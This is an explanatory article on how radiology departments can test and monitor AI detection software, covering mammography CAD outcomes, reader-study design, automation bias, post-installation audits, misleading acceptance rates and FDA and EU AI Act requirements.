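When the AI provides a draft report, the radiologist begins by checking its five statements. The one about a pneumothorax is easy to delete, because the lung's blood vessels continue beyond the supposed edge. The radiologist keeps the sentence about an effusion because it describes the rounded angle accurately. Nothing in the draft directs attention to the ribs, and the signed report includes a false effusion and misses a real rib finding.

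In the other design, the radiologist compares the angle with an earlier radiograph and records that it has not changed. The software then shows only the three flags that disagree with the first read. The radiologist has already explained the angle, quickly recognises the skin fold and looks again at the nodule. The radiologist could still wrongly decide that the nodule is a crossing vessel, as some of Toda and colleagues' doctors might have done, and the signed report would then omit a finding that the draft would have included.

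With the Singapore medians, the drafted report would take about 68 seconds, while a two-minute first read plus ten seconds for each of the three disagreements would take 150 seconds. Over 100 similar radiographs, the difference is about two and a quarter hours. A department could limit the extra time by asking for a recorded first read only where mistakes are most likely or most harmful, such as on portable radiographs of very ill patients, and using drafts for simpler images. But the radiologist must still search an image that the software classifies as simple, because it may contain a finding the software cannot detect.

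## Testing readers with the AI before installation and monitoring them after it

Whichever placement a department chooses, it still has to check whether its own radiologists report more accurately with the tool. Good experimental results do not guarantee that they will, as CAD for mammography showed. The FDA approved the first such software in 1998, after promising tests on selected mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients. Studies of ordinary practice then found little or no benefit.

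### How mammography CAD performed in practice

Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare results at those facilities before and after its introduction. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied digital mammograms from 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of these with CAD and 129,807 without it.

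| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities in Fenton's study, biopsies rose by about 20% after CAD was introduced, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, because it is based on only 156 cancers. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer it helped to find.

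A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres found less harm but still no gain in sensitivity. Specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% at the centres that introduced CAD, according to NEJM Clinician.

Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and still found no benefit, so inexperience with the software does not explain the result. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. When using CAD, they may have overlooked cancers it had not marked. But the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD, and the radiologists may have used it more often for difficult ones. The researchers advise caution in interpreting this subgroup's results.

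Prevalence partly explains the contrast with the experiments. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings instead of 32.2%, but also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%. That is about two extra recalls for each extra cancer, in a test where about a quarter of the women had cancer. If both rates changed by the same amounts in a population where five in every 1,000 women have cancer, there would be about 140 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

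All this software predates deep learning, and radiologists in the MASAI trial reached a higher sensitivity with newer AI. A current tool may therefore do better than CAD did, but a test on selected images is not enough to show this for a department.

### A reader study, step by step

A department can run a small experiment of its own before it switches the tool on. A useful model is *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings*, the 2021 experiment with six readers. They looked for nodules, consolidation, interstitial opacity (a fine haze or network of lines in the lung), pleural effusion and pneumothorax on 228 chest radiographs, half of them normal. The experiment was a randomised crossover: the readers interpreted every image both with and without AI, with a break in between. This avoids the fixed order that weakened the Nottingham experiment. The following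 steps build on that design:

1. Collect recent images from the wards and clinics that will use the tool, including portable ones, with the reason for each examination and any earlier images.
2. Have at least two experienced radiologists outline every finding without seeing the AI's output. They should use CT scans and later test results where these exist.
3. Run the software and compare its flags with the outlines. On 200 images like those in the earlier worked example, it would produce about 97 false flags but only six misses, so the department will have to add more misses from its archive.
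4. Divide the images into two halves at random. Each radiologist reads one half with AI and the other without it, and the display should work as it will in practice.
5. Wait at least four weeks so that the radiologists forget the images. Then repeat the session with the halves exchanged.
6. Ask the radiologists to mark the place of each finding and rate how sure they are. If a radiologist reports a nodule in the wrong lung, count one miss and one false positive.
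7. Calculate the results separately for each finding, and within each finding for correct and wrong AI output.

The 2021 experiment measured location and confidence together, as the probability that a reader rates a real abnormality as more suspicious than any false mark on a normal image. This probability rose from 0.90 without AI to 0.95 with it. Sensitivity per abnormality rose from 83% to 89.1% and specificity from 89.3% to 96.6%, and the readers were faster. But the software alone scored 0.96 on the combined measure, so it evidently made few mistakes on these images and the readers had few chances to be misled.

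The last step matters because gains and losses can cancel out. Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, six months apart. Of the cancers that appeared within a year, they identified 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it, so CAD seemed to have no effect overall, but the effect was different for visible masses that CAD had marked. Lehman and colleagues add that the radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if it contained no calcium specks and CAD had not marked it.

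A department should therefore compare readings with and without AI in four groups.

| AI output | What to compare | A sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | Share of these findings reported | Little or no gain, because readers reject correct flags |
| False flag | Share of these places reported as abnormal | An increase with AI |
| Miss | Share of these findings reported | A decrease with AI |
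| Correctly no flag | Share of these images with a false report | No decrease, although the AI gave good reason for one |

Randomising whether readers work with or without AI first helps separate the effect of AI from other changes between sessions. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked high-school students to look for arthritis on 50 knee radiographs, with and without AI, in two sessions 28 days apart. By one of the two reference standards, the students' odds of a correct answer were about 24% lower in the second session. If all of them had used AI second, AI would have appeared to make them worse. The experiment also lost 17 of its 68 participants between sessions, so a department should recruit more readers than it needs.

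The number of AI errors in the test limits how small a change it can detect. Suppose ten radiologists each read 30 findings that the AI missed, and report 70% of them without AI. If the 300 readings in each condition were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change with AI would extend about 7 percentage points either way, or about 10 points with five radiologists. The true uncertainty is usually greater because the readings are not independent. Even the smaller test could detect a loss as large as the Nottingham readers' 32 points, but it could easily miss a loss of 5 points.

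The radiologists also need to practice with the tool first, on images with a realistic share of wrong flags, unlike the all-correct examples in the aneurysm experiment. To find out whether a heatmap or text helps, the department needs a third condition that shows the same flags without the explanation. The department can test the heatmap itself without this experiment, as described earlier.

### Two distortions in reader studies

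A test set can change how radiologists read, even without AI. For *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread screening mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others in a set that had more abnormal cases than usual. The radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and their clinical results were more alike.

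In a reader study, this effect could make the unaided radiologists look worse than they are and leave more room for the AI to improve their results. The set also has far more disease than ordinary work, and a radiologist who expects a cancer on every second mammogram will be more willing to report one. The search experiments with rare targets suggest that the harm from AI misses could also be greater in practice than in the study. A department can reduce these problems, but not remove them, by mixing its selected images with many ordinary ones and not telling readers how many are abnormal.

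The second distortion comes from the reference labels. Baltay and colleagues took their knee radiographs from a public collection and trained their AI on other images and their labels from the same collection. They then scored the students twice, first against the collection's labels and then against the opinion of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel had not seen the labels, the AI's output or the students' answers.

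| Reference standard | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the public collection | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel, borderline images excluded | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The panel considered 23 of the 50 images borderline, and most of the apparent benefit came from these. Seeing the AI's answer changed 116 of the students' answers on these images from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong, as judged by the collection's labels. The AI had learned how the collection labeled borderline images, and its answers led the students to label them the same way. When the researchers instead counted all the borderline images as healthy, or all as arthritic, the AI had no significant effect.

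It is unclear which standard was closer to the truth. The panel members often disagreed with one another (kappa 0.18 on the five-grade scale). The AI agreed with the collection's labels less often where the panel rejected them, on 17 of those 28 images (61%) compared with 18 of the other 22 (82%). The participants were students reading knee images, so radiologists might respond differently.

Nobody in that experiment used AI to produce the labels. If radiologists see the AI's flags while labelling, the bias is more direct, because each false flag they accept is labelled as a real finding, and a reader who later rejects it is scored as wrong. The same bias arises when a department checks the AI against reports that radiologists signed with its help. In the earlier example with 1,000 radiographs, the tool produced 270 correct flags and 485 false ones. If radiologists accepted every correct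 flag and a fifth of the false ones, a comparison with their reports would give a positive predictive value of 49% instead of 36%.

### What to record after installation

Once the tool is in use, the department should record the following for each finding: the software version, the score, whether a flag appeared, what the radiologist wrote before seeing the AI output (if anything), the signed report and any later result. For four findings in the invented 72-year-old man, whose radiologist recorded a first reading before using the AI, the record might contain the following entries.

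| Finding | AI flag | First read | Signed report | Later check | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Yes | Reported | Reported | Gone on a repeat radiograph after treatment | Correct flag, already found by the reader |
| Nodule | Yes | Not reported | Reported | Confirmed by CT | Correct flag, accepted |
| Pleural effusion | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Same rounded angle on an earlier radiograph | False flag, rejected |
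| Rib fracture | Not on the tool's list | Reported | Reported | Confirmed by CT | Outside the tool's range |

Without the first read, the consolidation and the nodule would look the same in the record, even though the AI changed the report only for the nodule.

Follow-up results are easiest to obtain for findings that someone reported. If both the radiologist and the software miss a nodule, the patient may not have a CT scan for years, if ever, so the record will show no error. To find such misses, radiologists have to search a random sample of all the department's images for every finding on the tool's list, again without seeing the AI's output.

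The earlier worked example, with ten findings that each have a prevalence of 3%, gives an idea of the numbers.

| What to estimate | What to check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value, all findings together | 200 flags, from about 265 radiographs | 36%, give or take 7 points |
| Positive predictive value, one finding | 200 flags for that finding, from about 2,650 radiographs | 36%, give or take 7 points |
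| Sensitivity, all findings together | All ten findings on about 333 radiographs | 10 misses among 100 findings, so 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Sensitivity, one finding | That finding on about 3,330 radiographs | 10 misses among 100 findings, so 90% (83% to 94%) |

Checking flags takes less work than auditing radiographs. A hospital as large as the one in Singapore takes 2,650 chest radiographs in about a week, and staff need to look up only the 200 flags. An audit of 333 radiographs at two minutes each would take about 11 hours of radiologist time, or about 22 if two radiologists read every image. For a single finding, most departments would have to collect audit results over a year or more, or search their archive for confirmed cases.

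The department can also use the 200 checked flags to measure how often radiologists accept false ones. About 128 of the flags would be false. If radiologists had accepted 13 of these, the rate would be 10%, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 17%. The department should also calculate how often they accepted the 72 correct flags, since radiologists can lower the first rate by rejecting more flags of both kinds.

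The department can also track how often the tool flags each finding, which doesn't require a radiologist. In the worked example, the tool flags each finding on about 75 of every 1,000 radiographs, and chance alone would rarely move that number below 59 or above 92. If it jumps to 120 after a software update or a switch to a new X-ray machine, the department should check a sample of the new flags immediately. A stable number is less informative, because a tool can lose correct flags and gain false ones at the same rate.

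### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Departments and manufacturers often report how many flags radiologists accept, because the software can count this automatically. The number depends on both the tool and its readers. In the invented figures below, two departments each accept 90% of 200 flags.

| | Accurate tool, careful readers | Inaccurate tool, uncritical readers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 180 | 72 |
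| False flags | 20 | 128 |
| Correct flags accepted | 176 | 71 |
| False flags accepted | 4 | 109 |
| All flags accepted | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |

The uncritical readers put 109 false findings into their reports and the careful ones put in four. Only the later checks reveal the difference.

A high rate of accepted flags does not show that radiologists trust the software. *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* (Jones, Danaher and colleagues, 2021) studied software from Annalise-AI that checks for 124 findings. Eleven Australian radiologists used it for 2,972 consecutive examinations and saw its flags after their first read. They accepted 94.7% of its 3,796 flags for critical findings but recorded only 20 critical findings that they had missed themselves. Nearly all the accepted flags therefore matched something they had already seen, and they would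 have agreed with the software almost as often if they had ignored it.

The radiologists accepted 94% of the flags for a focal airspace opacity, but nobody checked the flags against CT or an independent panel, so the acceptance rate also does not show that they were right. In the Danish comparison, which included a product from the same manufacturer, no tool had more than 55% of its airspace flags correct. The two figures are not directly comparable because the patients, the definitions and probably the software versions differed, but the gap is large enough to justify an independent check.

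The count of AI misses in the Australian study is even harder to believe. The software produced about five flags per examination, or roughly 15,000, and the radiologists recorded only 16 findings that it had missed. That would be about one miss for every thousand findings. The radiologists probably overlooked some of the same findings as the software or did not take the time to record the ones they noticed.

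The study provides better evidence that the tool changed some reports. The radiologists said that it led to a significant change in 92 reports (3.1%), a change in the patient's management in 43 cases (1.4%) and a recommendation for further imaging in 29 (1.0%). Two of the lesions they had missed were lung cancer. Each radiologist decided what counted as significant, and the share of changed reports ranged from 0.6% to 11.8% across radiologists. Annalise-AI funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

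Rejected flags also helped show where to look for a fault. Radiologists rejected 28% of the flags for an acute rib fracture but only 3% of those for an enlarged heart. They also rejected about a fifth of the flags for a misplaced feeding tube. Jones and colleagues traced the feeding tube rejections to a low threshold and to the software's difficulty in telling a misplaced tube from one whose end lay outside the image. The developers later modified the software to address this.

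Radiologists can also agree with the software on most scans and still miss many findings. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes an evaluation of Aidoc's aneurysm software on 3,856 CT scans of the head and neck arteries at Northwell Health, a group of US hospitals. The software and the radiologists agreed in more than 96% of cases, but the radiologists had reported only 71.8% of the known aneurysms. Most patients had no aneurysm, so many of the agreements were on negative scans.

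| Calculated from the published percentages | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found, out of about 195 | 140 | 165 |
| Found by the other but not by this reader | 55 | 30 |
| False positives | 11 | 46 |
| Positive predictive value | 92.7% | 78.2% |

The radiologists never saw the AI's output, although the article's headline states that AI helps radiologists detect more aneurysms. The 55 extra cases would raise detection by 39% only if radiologists accepted every correct flag. If they accepted two-thirds, as Toda and colleagues' doctors did, they would detect about 37 more aneurysms. They would also have to reject up to 46 false flags.

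The researchers appear to have counted only aneurysms that the radiologists or the software found, since the 140 and the extra 55 in the table add up to the total. If so, any aneurysms that both missed were left out, and the true sensitivities would be lower than 71.8% and 84.6%. A hospital that audits only the disagreements between its radiologists and its software will also overlook findings that both missed.

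### What regulators ask for

In the United States, FDA classifies radiology software by what it does for the reader. Besides triage software, the categories include detection software, which marks suspicious places, and diagnostic software, which assesses a lesion, for example by estimating how likely it is to be cancer. Some products combine detection and diagnosis. In its rules, FDA asks manufacturers of detection and diagnostic software to test whether the product improves readers' performance as intended. Triage software is judged mainly on whether urgent images reach a doctor sooner. A department that treats a triage alert as a second opinion is therefore using the software in a way the manufacturer may never have tested.

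FDA has also published guiding principles with the Canadian and British regulators (*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2024). The principles recommend telling users the device's intended use, performance, known limitations and, when available, the logic behind its output. They are not binding, and "when available" allows for products that don't explain their output. A buyer can still use them as a list of questions, and should also ask for the manufacturer's reader study, with results split by whether the AI's output was correct.

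The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about the reader. Its article on human oversight requires manufacturers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Radiology software usually counts as high-risk because EU medical device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale.

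These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, the existing medical device rules govern this software.

The Act sets no acceptable rate of automation bias and prescribes no test for it, so a manufacturer could try to meet the duty with a warning in the manual. A reader study that measures how radiologists respond to the AI's false flags and misses would be much stronger evidence. Hospitals' duties will include assigning oversight to trained staff, monitoring the system and keeping its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for many findings. Fenton and colleagues waited a year after each mammogram before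 counting cancer as absent, and a department that deleted its logs after six months could not link a cancer diagnosed in the eleventh month to a flag the radiologist had rejected.
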